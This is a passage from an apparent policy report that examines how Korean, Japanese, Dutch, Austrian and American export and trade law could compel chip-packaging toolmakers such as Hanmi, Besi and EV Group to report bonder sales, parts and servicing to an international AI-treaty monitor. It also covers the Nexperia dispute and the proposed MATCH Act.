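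The Act's definitions help explain why the move worked. Article 5 applies the Act to what a Japanese company's employees and agents do abroad on its business. A subsidiary incorporated in Korea is a different company, and it exports nothing from Japan when it sells to a Korean customer. The same distinction would matter for service. The Act would cover an engineer whom Disco sent from Tokyo to Taiwan, but generally not a technician hired by a Taiwanese subsidiary, unless the technician was acting as the parent's agent.

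A reporting rule in Korea alone would have a similar weakness if it applied only when a bonder left the country, because Hanmi could ship parts to a foreign subsidiary and assemble the machines there. The danger is probably smaller for whole machines than the chemicals case suggests. In 2019 Japanese suppliers risked losing important customers, while a reporting duty would mean little more for Hanmi than paperwork and some annoyed buyers, and few companies would move a precision assembly line to avoid that.

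Parts and service could escape Korean oversight much more easily. Hanmi's subsidiary in Taiwan or Singapore could buy heaters directly from a Japanese ceramics firm and send a local engineer to fit them. Korean customs would see neither the part nor the visit, even though the machine might be running at full capacity.

The parent company would often still have the information. Suppose Disco sells blades to its Taiwanese subsidiary, which sells them on to a packaging plant. The first sale is an international transaction under Japanese law, and Article 55-8 allows the minister to ask for related information, which could include the final customer's identity. Information about a part that the subsidiary bought and sold entirely outside Japan would be harder to get, because there would be no Japanese transaction for the request to relate to.

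Korea's Act similarly treats a company formed under foreign law as a foreigner, even if a Korean company owns it. Sending listed technology to that subsidiary counts as an export, but the Act gives Korea no clear authority over what the subsidiary does next. Article 7 lets the minister ask Korean companies for data about their business abroad, but its stated purpose is to plan trade promotion, so using it to track bonders for a treaty would be open to legal challenge.

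A better rule would place the duty on the parent company, as Singapore could do with ASMPT, instead of applying it only when goods cross the border. The duty would then still apply if Hanmi moved production to a subsidiary abroad. The rule would fail, though, if Hanmi sold the subsidiary or the host state forbade the subsidiary to send records to Korea.

### Passing the records to a monitor

A government may have the authority to collect the records but not to hand them over. Under Korea's Article 9, for example, the minister may obtain company data to carry out a trade treaty, but officials may not pass confidential business information to anyone else without the consent of whoever provided it. Article 27 imposes a similar duty on officials who handle strategic items.

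Consent could solve part of the problem. Under Article 9, it has to come from the provider of the data, which would be the toolmaker rather than the packaging plant. The Act would therefore let Hanmi agree to share a list of SK hynix's bonders without SK hynix's approval. Hanmi's contracts might still forbid this, and a toolmaker that values the customer would probably refuse.

Korea's industrial technology law could be a second obstacle. A bonder log showing how SK hynix bonds each layer might contain national core technology, and sending it to an international body might then count as an export that the ministry must clear. A list of serial numbers and addresses or a bare count of placements should not raise this issue, which is another reason for a monitor to ask for less detail.

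In Japan, Article 69-4 lets ministers share information with foreign authorities that enforce comparable rules on inward investment. Those authorities must be able to provide equivalent information in return, guarantee the same level of confidentiality and use the information only for their own duties. They also need Japan's consent before using it in criminal proceedings. The article has no provision for export or service records, and it refers to the authorities of foreign countries, not to international organisations.

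It might still be lawful for Japan to share toolmakers' records, because the Act has no general ban on doing so. But Japanese civil servants have a duty of secrecy, and few would hand over a company's customer list just because the Act doesn't forbid it. A clause expressly allowing this would be much safer. The Japanese parliament may have an opportunity to add one. In January 2026, a government advisory body published proposals to revise the investment-screening rules, according to Chambers' *Publication of the Report on the Appropriate Framework*.

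Korea and Japan already share some enforcement information with other governments. Yoon & Yang describe closer coordination between Korea's customs service and two American agencies. This coordination helps investigators pursue a particular illegal shipment. A treaty monitor would also want the records of lawful customers every year, and those customers have a much stronger claim to confidentiality.

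### What would need new legislation

Ratifying an AI agreement would give Korea and Japan some of the legal authority they lack. Both constitutions give ratified treaties domestic legal force, so a clause requiring supplier declarations could justify sharing the data despite the ordinary secrecy rules. Ratification would not be enough to make companies cooperate, because a treaty addressed to states seldom specifies which form a toolmaker must file or what happens if it refuses.

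| What the monitor would want | Change needed in Korea | Change needed in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Past exports of machines | Possibly none if the agreement counts as a trade treaty under Article 9; a penalty for refusal would help | Probably none under Article 55-8; a larger fine would help |
| Past service visits and parts orders | An explicit duty, because Article 9 leaves too much room for dispute | Probably none for dealings with foreign customers |
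| Regular reports in future | A new reporting duty | A cabinet order could attach reports to permits under Articles 25(6) and 48; a new duty would be simpler |
| Records of foreign subsidiaries | A duty on the parent company | A duty on the parent company, covering parts that never pass through Japan |
| Sales to plants at home | Possibly none under Article 9 | A new duty, because the Act concerns international transactions |
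| Transfer to an international body | An exception to Articles 9 and 27 | An explicit sharing clause |

Japan could therefore begin with its existing law, while Korea, which matters far more for HBM bonders, would need a new act to require most of the regular reporting. We are moderately confident in this difference, because the Korean text used here dates from 2016 and the government has amended the Act since. While parliament debated the bill, Korean ministers might persuade Hanmi, SEMES and Hanwha to report voluntarily, since all three depend on the government's goodwill for other permits and support.

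The larger obstacle is probably political. China bought about half of Japan's exports of chip-making equipment in the first three quarters of 2024, and Allen and Goldston attribute Korea's caution over export controls partly to fear of Chinese retaliation. A reporting duty that covered customers in every country would be less provocative, as it would be if Singapore imposed one, but toolmakers would then also have to report on Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. All three have influence in Seoul or Tokyo and would not want outsiders to know how many bonders they have.

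Korea and Japan would do best to act together, because buyers could otherwise get bonders or heaters from whichever country had no rule. Under a joint rule, each heater could also keep the same identification number from the ceramics firm to the packaging plant, so that the monitor would not count a heater twice if it was made in Japan and resold by Hanmi.

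## What Dutch and Austrian law can require

Korean and Japanese toolmakers supply most of the bonders that stack memory today, but two European firms make machines that a monitor would also want to count. Besi, in the Netherlands, leads in hybrid bonding, which HBM makers may adopt for taller stacks. EV Group, in Austria, makes wafer bonders. Both firms export under an EU regulation that leaves licensing and investigation to national authorities. The Dutch government used an emergency law against the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, and China's response gives some idea of the risks of compelling a firm.

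### Besi and EV Group

By the end of 2025, Besi had received more than 150 orders for hybrid bonders from 18 customers, according to its 2025 annual report. That year, Besi and Applied Materials, which owns 9 percent of Besi, installed six production lines with 30 of these machines at a leading maker of logic chips. So far, customers use hybrid bonders commercially for high-end processors, but Besi expects their use to spread to HBM within about three years.

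A register of these machines would be short, but omitting even one would be serious because each can handle so much production. Besi rates its current hybrid bonder at 2,000 placements an hour. At that speed, running the 6,000 hours a year assumed earlier, one machine could stack memory for 125,000 accelerators, five times as many as the TC bonder in the previous example. A real line would be slower. The most advanced machines cost €2 million to €3.5 million and take six to nine months to deliver, so monitors could learn of new capacity early from Besi's order book, as they could from ASMPT's.

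Five customers and research institutes had also ordered the TC Next, Besi's advanced TC bonder, by the end of 2025. But Besi's less advanced machines may matter more for China. Besi's orders rose by 63.6 percent from the first half of 2025 to the second, and Besi names Chinese packaging contractors buying for AI applications as a main reason. Asian contractors were mostly ordering flip-chip bonders and machines that place several chips in one module, which a register limited to TC and hybrid bonders would miss.

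EV Group is a private company based in St. Florian am Inn, near the German border, and it publishes much less than Besi. Its temporary bonders glue a memory wafer to a stiff carrier so the wafer survives grinding, and a companion machine later separates them. It also makes machines that bond whole wafers together and machines that clean and prepare chips for hybrid bonding.

A machine that handles whole wafers accounts for a lot of output. For illustration, if a temporary bonder processed 20 wafers an hour for 6,000 hours a year, and each wafer yielded 500 good memory chips, it would prepare enough chips each year for 625,000 accelerators of the kind used in the earlier example. EV Group has competitors, including SUSS in Germany and Tokyo Electron in Japan, so its records would cover only part of the world's thinning lines.

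### Which state could reach which records

Besi has moved most of its operations to Asia and builds only highly customised machines in Europe. Its Asian sites handle the rest of production, along with purchasing, software support and tooling. One business unit in Singapore runs the spare-parts business worldwide. Product development remains in Europe, partly at Radfeld in Austria, the home of Datacon, a bonder maker that Besi bought.

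The table infers from this layout what each state could probably obtain.

| State | Records probably within its reach | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Besi's group order book and reports to its board | Routine service files at Asian offices |
| Austria | Besi's designs and software at Radfeld; EV Group's central records | Files that EV Group's foreign subsidiaries keep locally |
| Singapore | Besi's spare-parts orders worldwide | Machines that Besi ships from other countries |
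| Malaysia | Production and shipping records for many Besi machines | Use and movement after delivery |
| China | Files at Besi's Leshan site and its local service offices | Chinese law may stop the files from leaving |

Singapore could therefore learn about Besi as well as ASMPT. If it required toolmakers to report parts orders, the requirement would also cover Besi's replacement parts for plants in Taiwan, Korea and China, even though Besi is a Dutch company.

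Besi's Dutch parent wholly owns its subsidiaries, and its management reviews orders and revenue every month with the heads of product groups and factories. Dutch officials could therefore ask headquarters in Duiven for a list of machines without searching an office in Malaysia. Service records would take longer to collect, because Besi has about 250 sales and service staff spread over 13 regional offices, and some visits may leave only a brief note in a local file.

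### The common list and national additions

The EU Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Exporters need a licence to send anything listed in its Annex I out of the EU. They apply for it in the country where they are established, so Besi's Austrian subsidiary would apply in Austria and its Dutch parent in the Netherlands. Most sales between EU countries need no licence.

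The common list mainly implements controls that states have agreed in international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, as the European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) explains. But the 2025 update also included items on which those groups had not reached unanimous agreement, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. EU governments had endorsed these additions, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents those governments, had two months to object to the update. The Commission could presumably add bonders in the same way, without Russia's consent.

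A member state can move faster on its own, because Article 9 lets it require licences for unlisted items on grounds of public security or human rights. It must notify the Commission, which publishes the national lists. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the latest compilation appeared in July 2026 and that national entries normally apply to every destination outside the EU's customs territory.

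Article 10 lets other member states use those lists to require licences. If Austria listed temporary bonders, for example, Germany could require SUSS to get a licence for a particular shipment, but only if it first told the company that the shipment raised a security concern. Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* warns that the growth of national lists could create a patchwork of rules within the single market. A monitor would then have good records of one firm's machines and almost none of its competitor's.

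### Do bonders need a licence today?

The Netherlands introduced its own list of chip equipment in 2023 with the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette. The November 2025 version, in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), covers certain machines for cleaning, deposition, lithography and inspection, but has no entry for TC bonders, hybrid bonders or wafer bonders.

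That list had shrunk because the EU had just moved some Dutch entries to the common list. The chip tools in Mondaq's *European Commission revises dual use list* (2025) include equipment for lithography, etching and deposition, but again no bonders. Besi said that trade restrictions did not reduce its revenue or orders in 2024 or 2025, which is consistent with bonders not being listed, though a company can also sell well under licence.

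The Commission has since changed the common list again. AEB's *Check your material master* reports that a new version took effect on 20 November 2026 and added more chip equipment, including deposition tools. The list probably still doesn't require an EU licence for bonders, but confidence is low to moderate because the additions are so recent. The EU's catch-all rule for unlisted goods covers weapons of mass destruction and military uses in countries under an arms embargo.

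The Dutch minister could list bonders within a few months. An earlier expansion of the list was published on 15 January 2025 and took effect on 1 April (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*, 2025). The minister justified it by citing the military uses of advanced chips and the exceptional Dutch position in the chip industry, and expected it to affect very few companies. The same reasoning could apply to bonders for AI accelerators.

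A Dutch listing would do little to help count Besi's machines, however. A bonder shipped from a Malaysian factory to Taiwan is not an EU export, and EU law has no equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule. The listing would mainly cover designs, software and parts that Besi sent from Europe to its Asian factories. The Dutch authorities could still get a count by granting one broad licence for these transfers, on condition that Besi reported every machine it built with them.

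### Parts, software and repairs

For equipment already on the Dutch list, the rules also cover specially designed parts and accessories, software for using the equipment and the technology needed to use it. In EU export law, "use" includes installation, maintenance and repair. If the Netherlands listed hybrid bonders in the same way, Besi would need a licence to send a purpose-built bond head, a software update or a repair manual out of the EU. It might not need one for a plain ceramic heater that fitted many machines, because the heater would not be specially designed for a listed machine.

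The Dutch list also covers equipment that raises the hourly output of certain lithography machines by at least 1 percent. A similar entry for upgrades that make bonders faster could alert a monitor that the placement rate in its formula is out of date.

The licence application itself provides information. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax and customs administration, has a form for listed chip equipment that also covers software and technology. An exporter can use it for a trial application to learn how the authorities would treat a planned sale, so officials may hear of a machine before the customer has ordered it.

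Repair visits are much harder to cover. The EU regulation's definition of technical assistance includes repairs, training and advice by telephone, but Article 8 requires a licence only when the work concerns a listed item and the authorities have told the provider that it may serve one of the weapons or military uses described above. It also exempts the minimum work needed to install, maintain or repair a machine that already has an export licence. A member state may extend the rule to unlisted items, but only for those same uses. The CSIS comparison found a similar general limit on allied services controls.

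An engineer who flew from Radfeld to adjust an unlisted bonder in Wuhan would therefore normally need no licence. The Dutch chip rules are also based partly on the Strategic Services Act, which covers electronic transfers of software and technology as well as technical help. That makes it easier to control an emailed repair manual, but it does not mean that every repair needs a licence.

A government that controls parts and software can have considerable influence over servicing. Press reports in August 2024 said that the Netherlands might not renew some of ASML's licences to supply parts and service in China. ASML was still servicing Chinese plants in 2026, so the government had not stopped the work altogether. The government can also ask for records each time a licence comes up for renewal.

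### What companies must keep, and who may see it

Article 27 of the EU regulation requires exporters of dual-use items to keep detailed records for at least five years. The records include the description and quantity of the goods, the recipient and, where the exporter knows them, the final user and use. Providers of technical assistance must also keep records, but only for work that Article 8 covers, which leaves out most bonder repairs.

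Article 28 is more promising because it requires member states to enable their authorities to gather information on any order or transaction involving dual-use items. Their powers may include entering premises. The definition of dual-use items extends beyond the common list, so officials could argue that a bonder qualifies because it helps to make chips with military uses, and ask a company where it had shipped its machines.

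But like Singapore's powers, this power exists to enforce export rules and would hardly support a yearly census. Dutch administrative law similarly lets inspectors demand business records, and obliges companies to cooperate, only as far as the inspectors reasonably need to enforce the law in question. A permanent reporting scheme would therefore need a reporting duty or a licence condition.

National authorities already share information with one another and the Commission, partly through a secure electronic system. Dutch and Austrian officials could use these exchanges to compare Besi's order book in Duiven with development records in Radfeld. The regulation does not provide for routine transfers of customer records to an international monitor, so an AI agreement would need a clause allowing such transfers and protecting trade secrets. The EU might also have to join the agreement or authorise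 its members to do so, because trade policy is an EU power.

### Austria's foreign trade act

Austria applies the EU regulation through its Foreign Trade Act of 2011. The economy ministry issues licences and supervises exporters. The Act sets the penalties and also allows national restrictions for reasons such as public security and international obligations. Once Austria joined an AI treaty, the ministry could probably use these powers to require export licences for bonders, but it would have to comply with EU law.

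The Act already implements much of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so Austrian officials, like Singapore's, have experience turning company records into treaty reports. Those provisions concern chemicals, so parliament would have to create a similar duty for packaging tools. This account of Austria's powers is moderately certain, but how far the ministry could go by decree is less certain.

Austrian law should nevertheless work better on EV Group than Dutch law does on Besi, because EV Group builds its machines mainly in Austria. When the company ships one to Korea or Taiwan, it files an EU export declaration, even if no licence is necessary. The ministry could compare those declarations with EV Group's serial numbers. Service records would again be weaker, since EV Group has subsidiaries in its main Asian markets.

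### Nexperia, 2025–2026

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers need in large numbers. It belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Europe but has packaged most of its chips at a plant in Dongguan, in southern China.

According to the law firm CMS, the Dutch economy ministry believed that Nexperia was not honouring its agreements with the ministry, and feared that knowledge and production capacity would move to China. On 30 September 2025 the minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act that let the minister block or reverse important company decisions while ordinary production continued. The order could last at most a year, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*, which traces the Act to 1952.

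A court took the more drastic steps. In October the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, at the request of other directors, and it later appointed a temporary director. It also placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator, which removed the Chinese owner's voting majority but not its ownership. The minister's order played no role in the court's decision to keep these measures, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. The emergency law therefore accounts for only part of the change of control.

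China responded within days, banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese affiliates and subcontractors on 4 October. The resulting shortage disrupted car production around the world. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) described deliveries resuming by mid-November. The minister suspended the order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. The order was limited to one year, so it would have expired by the autumn of 2026 in any case.

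After the court's first measures, Nexperia's Chinese divisions split from those in Europe and South-East Asia, and the company's production chain broke down. On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation and kept its measures in place. Nexperia welcomed the ruling and expected the investigation to last several months (*Update on company developments*, 2026).

Wingtech went to court in China, and by September a court in Dongguan had ordered a freeze on about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, ITEC, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. The court also froze Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries. ITEC, which China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026) describes as a Dutch maker of semiconductor equipment, builds machines that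 attach chips to packages. The dispute has therefore already reduced a Dutch packaging toolmaker's control over its assets.

In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and Nexperia's own Chinese unit in the Netherlands for damages it put at $2 billion. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports the lawsuit and a Dutch injunction protecting Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU. Nexperia alleges that the defendants built a competing supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

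On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber imposed further restrictions on Wingtech and ordered it to withdraw certain claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that Wingtech rejects the ruling, plans to appeal and believes it has no legal effect in China. By mid-November Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70 percent of their value since the start of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

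### Could the same law make Besi report?

The Dutch state intervened quickly in Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, which is meant to secure supplies in an emergency. The order restricted what the company could do with its own business, to keep production and knowledge in Europe. Making a toolmaker report on its customers is a very different task. Even if ministers can demand some information under the Act, they would have to connect the demand to a threatened shortage, and a list of working bonders in Wuhan or Icheon has no obvious connection to one.

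The time limit would be another difficulty, because a monitor needs records for as long as the agreement lasts and the Nexperia order could run for only a year. Repeated emergency orders would be easy to challenge in court, and each renewal would alarm customers.

China's reaction also doesn't show how it would respond to a reporting duty. The Dutch order threatened a Chinese owner's control of a company it had bought. Besi has no Chinese parent, and under a reporting duty it could keep selling to its Chinese customers. China could still retaliate against Besi, though. Besi relies on suppliers around its Malaysian and Chinese factories for nearly all the modules in its machines, and about 12 percent of its costs are in Chinese currency. An export ban on its Chinese operations could delay machines for customers elsewhere.

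Owning a subsidiary may not be enough to obtain its records. In the split within Nexperia, the Dutch managers lost effective control of the Chinese business within weeks, although the company wholly owned major subsidiaries there. Besi's headquarters might also be unable to obtain service files from China during a dispute, whatever Dutch law required. If Besi's subsidiaries sent monthly lists to the Netherlands, as ASMPT's could to Singapore, the Netherlands would at least have the records sent before the dispute.

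## The MATCH Act and American reach over foreign toolmakers

Governments other than a toolmaker's home state can also give it orders. The United States applies its export law to many machines that foreign companies build abroad, even when the home state has no rule of its own. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress since April 2026, would extend that reach to servicing and set a deadline for allied governments to adopt similar controls. By early December, its supporters had nearly got it included in the annual defence bill.

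### How American law reaches a foreign bonder

The main instrument is the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain products made abroad with American technology. Washington used it against Huawei in 2020. In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added versions for chip equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Each version covers only certain combinations of item, destination, customer and use.

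Even if Hanmi assembled a TC bonder in Korea without any American parts, its controller would still contain chips, and nearly every plant that makes such chips uses American machines. The December rule can treat an essential component like this as a sufficient link to the United States. Almost any modern bonder would have that link, so whether the rule covers a bonder depends on the machine's type, its buyer and the country it leaves from.

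The rule exempted equipment shipped from about thirty countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Austria, but not from South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan or Malaysia. The three largest sellers of HBM bonders in 2025, Hanmi, SEMES and ASMPT, are all based in places without an exemption. Besi may be exposed too, because it builds many of its machines in Malaysia.

No bonder appears to need an American licence for export to China simply because of its type. The strict export-control entries cover equipment for steps such as etching, deposition and lithography. An older, looser category includes some machines that attach chips, but goods in that category can go to most Chinese customers without a licence.

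The controls on end use are harder to apply. They restrict supplies to plants making "advanced-node" chips, which since December 2024 have included DRAM chips with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias. HBM chips would normally meet that definition. But the controls apply only to items already under American law, and they exempt later steps, such as packaging, that do not raise the chip's level of technology. A separate plant that stacks finished memory chips could probably rely on that exception, but it is less clear whether a DRAM plant that does its own stacking could.

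The customer matters more, because the Commerce Department marks some firms on its Entity List with "Footnote 5", which brings certain foreign-made equipment under American law when one of those firms is involved in the sale. That equipment appears to include the looser category, so Hanmi would probably need an American licence to ship a bonder to a marked firm. The December additions did not include CXMT, the Chinese DRAM maker with the most obvious use for HBM bonders. Confidence in this account is moderate, because whether a particular bonder needs a licence depends on its specifications.

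The Bureau of Industry and Security also clarified that a software key has the same kind of classification as the software or hardware it unlocks, including keys that renew an existing licence. If bonders with the expiring licences discussed earlier came under American export controls, a monitor might need Washington's permission to send the codes that kept them running.

### What the bill would add

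Congressman Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as H.R. 8170 on 2 April. Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim followed with S. 4281 on 13 April. Both bills would require American officials to identify the equipment that China cannot match and the plants that should not have it. Officials would then have to ask allied governments to block exports of that equipment to China and any supplies or servicing for the listed plants.

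Allies would have 150 days to act, with one possible 90-day extension. If an ally had not acted by then, the Commerce Department would impose the controls itself. It could claim jurisdiction over the foreign machine directly or restrict the American components inside it.

Baumgartner offered a softer version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for the committee's markup on 22 April.

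| | House bill as introduced | House substitute | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms named in the text | 15 | None; identifies some through an earlier law | 5 |
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
| Servicing at listed plants | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required | Licence required, with a policy of refusal |
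| Tools that make through-silicon vias | Named | Not named | Named |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years | None |

The five firms in the Senate bill are CXMT, YMTC, SMIC, Huawei and Hua Hong, another contract chipmaker. The original House bill adds ten companies, most of them toolmakers. The substitute relies partly on a 2022 procurement law that names SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, but the substitute covers each firm's plants only if American controls already restricted that firm on 1 January 2026. CXMT probably meets this condition, since KLA was already treating it as a restricted customer in 2022.

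All three texts define servicing identically and very broadly. It covers installation, calibration, repair, diagnosis, training, software updates and advice on the process, whether on site or remotely. An engineer who visited CXMT only to read a bonder's placement counter might be "diagnosing" or "testing" the machine. Without an exception for monitoring, even the signed-counter scheme could need a licence.

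### Does it cover packaging tools?

None of the texts names a bonder, a grinder or a dicing machine. The closest items are the tools for through-silicon vias in the two original bills. These tools make and fill the holes that connect the layers of HBM, but they are used before stacking begins.

Officials could still add bonders. The original bills cover any chip equipment that could fall under American jurisdiction and that China does not make both in sufficient volume and to the market leader's standard. The Senate bill sets that volume at 75 percent of current demand from the countries it targets. For example, if those countries wanted 100 HBM bonders a year, officials could list the machine when Chinese firms could make only 70 as good as Hanmi's, but not when they could make 80. Both original bills fix the comparison at the date of enactment, so later progress by Chinese toolmakers would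 not by itself remove a bonder.

The controls on customers would have more immediate effect. For a listed plant, the ban covers every "applicable item". The term includes foreign products that contain any controlled American content, or chips presumed to come from American technology. A TC bonder sold to CXMT would almost certainly count, whether or not officials had listed bonders as a type. A plain ceramic heater might not, because it contains no chips, but the toolmaker's engineer would have to service the bonder to fit it.

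The texts differ most over independent packaging companies. The original House bill includes any facility "manufacturing at the direction of" a listed firm, which could cover a contractor stacking memory for CXMT or packaging processors for Huawei. The Senate version could cover a contractor with a joint development agreement. The substitute drops both clauses, so it would leave out many contractors unless officials decided that packaging counted as producing advanced-node chips.

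Both original bills exempt an existing foreign-owned "fabrication facility" in China, which protects Samsung's and SK hynix's memory plants there. The substitute changes the phrase to "manufacturing facility", which a packaging plant could more easily claim to be.

The House texts treat Hong Kong as part of the country of concern and restrict supplies to toolmakers headquartered there. ASMPT is headquartered in Singapore, so this restriction should not apply to it, but a company that moved its management to Hong Kong to avoid Singaporean reporting could lose access to American parts.

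A deadline measured in months gives buyers time to stockpile, and the bills acknowledge this risk. Hanmi's June 2026 contract with SK hynix allowed twelve weeks for delivery. On that schedule, a Chinese buyer that ordered a similar bonder on the day the act took effect could receive it more than two months before the 150 days ran out.

### Reports to Congress, but not from toolmakers

Officials would send Congress annual reports listing the controlled equipment, the restricted plants or their owners, and the allies' controls. A treaty monitor would like to see those lists. But the bills do not require toolmakers to report where their machines are, when they service them or how many parts they sell. The House substitute comes closest. It would require officials to set up a confidential channel for companies to volunteer information.

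Licensing could produce records as a by-product. If Hanmi had to apply for a licence before repairing a bonder at CXMT, the application would probably identify the plant, the machine and the work. But a firm that expects a refusal has little reason to apply, so a strict policy of denial would produce very few of these records. The substitute's licence requirement for servicing is more useful to a monitor, provided officials grant some licences. They might not, because a later clause could be read as applying the same presumption of refusal to servicing as to exports.

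The substitute also requires the Commerce Department to write to the heads of foreign toolmakers, describing their obligations and the penalties for violating them. Under American export law, a person who wilfully breaks the rules can be imprisoned for up to 20 years, and a company can lose the right to buy American goods. The penalty for ignoring a Japanese request for information is far smaller, a fine of 500,000 yen.

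### From the committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. The vote was 36 to 8. The House substitute that Baumgartner offered that day no longer names cryogenic etching tools, which the original bill covered regardless of their performance.

Supporters then looked for a larger bill that could include the MATCH Act. In July, congressional sources said that the Senate's annual defence bill would include it and two bills on AI chips, according to a news report reproduced in the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Beijing condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

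On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) says in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that congressional leaders might release the package within days. The version Faisal describes keeps the 150-day deadline but softens the servicing rule, letting a company such as ASML service restricted tools in China with American permission. Confidence in that last detail is low until Congress publishes the text.

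### The argument between allies

Supporters of the bill say that allied toolmakers undo American controls by selling and servicing what American firms cannot. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, calls this "allied asymmetry" and says it puts American companies at a disadvantage. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations adds there that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest. Other supporters would prefer allies to act voluntarily. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supports working with allies first and using extraterritorial controls second, in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner.

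YMTC's experience supports part of this argument, because Dutch and Japanese firms could continue servicing their machines there after the Americans left. The complaint about fairness is much weaker for HBM bonders, because Korean firms dominate that market. If Hanmi stopped serving Chinese customers, few American companies would gain sales, and Chinese toolmakers might gain more.

The Dutch government mainly objects to Washington making the decision. It called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). A week later, on a visit to Beijing, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said the Netherlands would always make its own decisions on export controls (The News International, *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*, 2026).

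Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) reports that his priority was to get the MATCH Act out of the defence bill, and that he planned to seek support from other EU trade ministers. The next day, ten Dutch lawmakers proposed that the government urge the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions.

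The Dutch have money at stake as well as a principle. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. But the Netherlands has restricted some of ASML's exports under its own law, which shows that the principle is more than a cover for the company's interests. A Dutch government could accept a reporting duty in a treaty it had signed and still reject the same duty if it came from the US Commerce Department.

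### What a treaty could use

The United States could use its jurisdiction to support monitoring if it asked for information instead of forbidding work. For example, the Commerce Department could bring bonders under its rules and then issue a general licence for servicing them, on condition that the toolmaker reported each machine's serial number, location and placement count. This could cover Hanmi and ASMPT before Korea or Singapore passed a reporting law. Toolmakers would also find it hard to avoid the rules by moving production, because their bonders would still contain chips made with American tools.

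But the reports would depend on access that China can withdraw. Its commerce ministry can order companies not to comply with foreign laws that it considers improper, and ASMPT's Chinese subsidiaries would find such an order hard to ignore. Chinese plants could also switch to Chinese bonders, and Washington would receive no reports on those.

Beijing would have good reason to distrust a system run by the agency that restricts its chip industry. A bonder count sent to the Commerce Department would help a monitor, but it would also help American officials choose the next plant to cut off. Sending the reports directly to an international body would reduce this problem but not remove it, as long as the legal duty to report came from a law that was written to deny China equipment and names CXMT among its targets.

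The strict versions of the MATCH Act could also obstruct a future agreement. Suppose China offered to let Hanmi's engineers read counters at CXMT in return for permission to repair the bonders. An American president could not easily accept, because the law would require officials to refuse the repairs. Nor could Korea easily accept on its own. If it had adopted matching controls and then relaxed them for the treaty, the bill would require the United States to reimpose American controls within 60 days of finding that Korea had materially weakened its controls. The waiver only extends the original deadline, so Congress would probably have to amend the law. A version that let officials license servicing would make such a bargain easier.

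If China stayed outside a treaty, its members might reasonably decide that slowing Chinese packaging mattered more than observing it. The MATCH Act would suit that purpose, but they would lose some of their best information about CXMT. If China joined, American jurisdiction over toolmakers would be more useful as a backup. Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands could impose the reporting duty themselves, and Washington could act against a firm that moved elsewhere to escape it. China would find this easier to accept if the treaty spelled out the American role in advance and the same duty covered packaging plants in the United States, including the one SK hynix is building in Indiana.

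## Customer secrecy and two American requests for data

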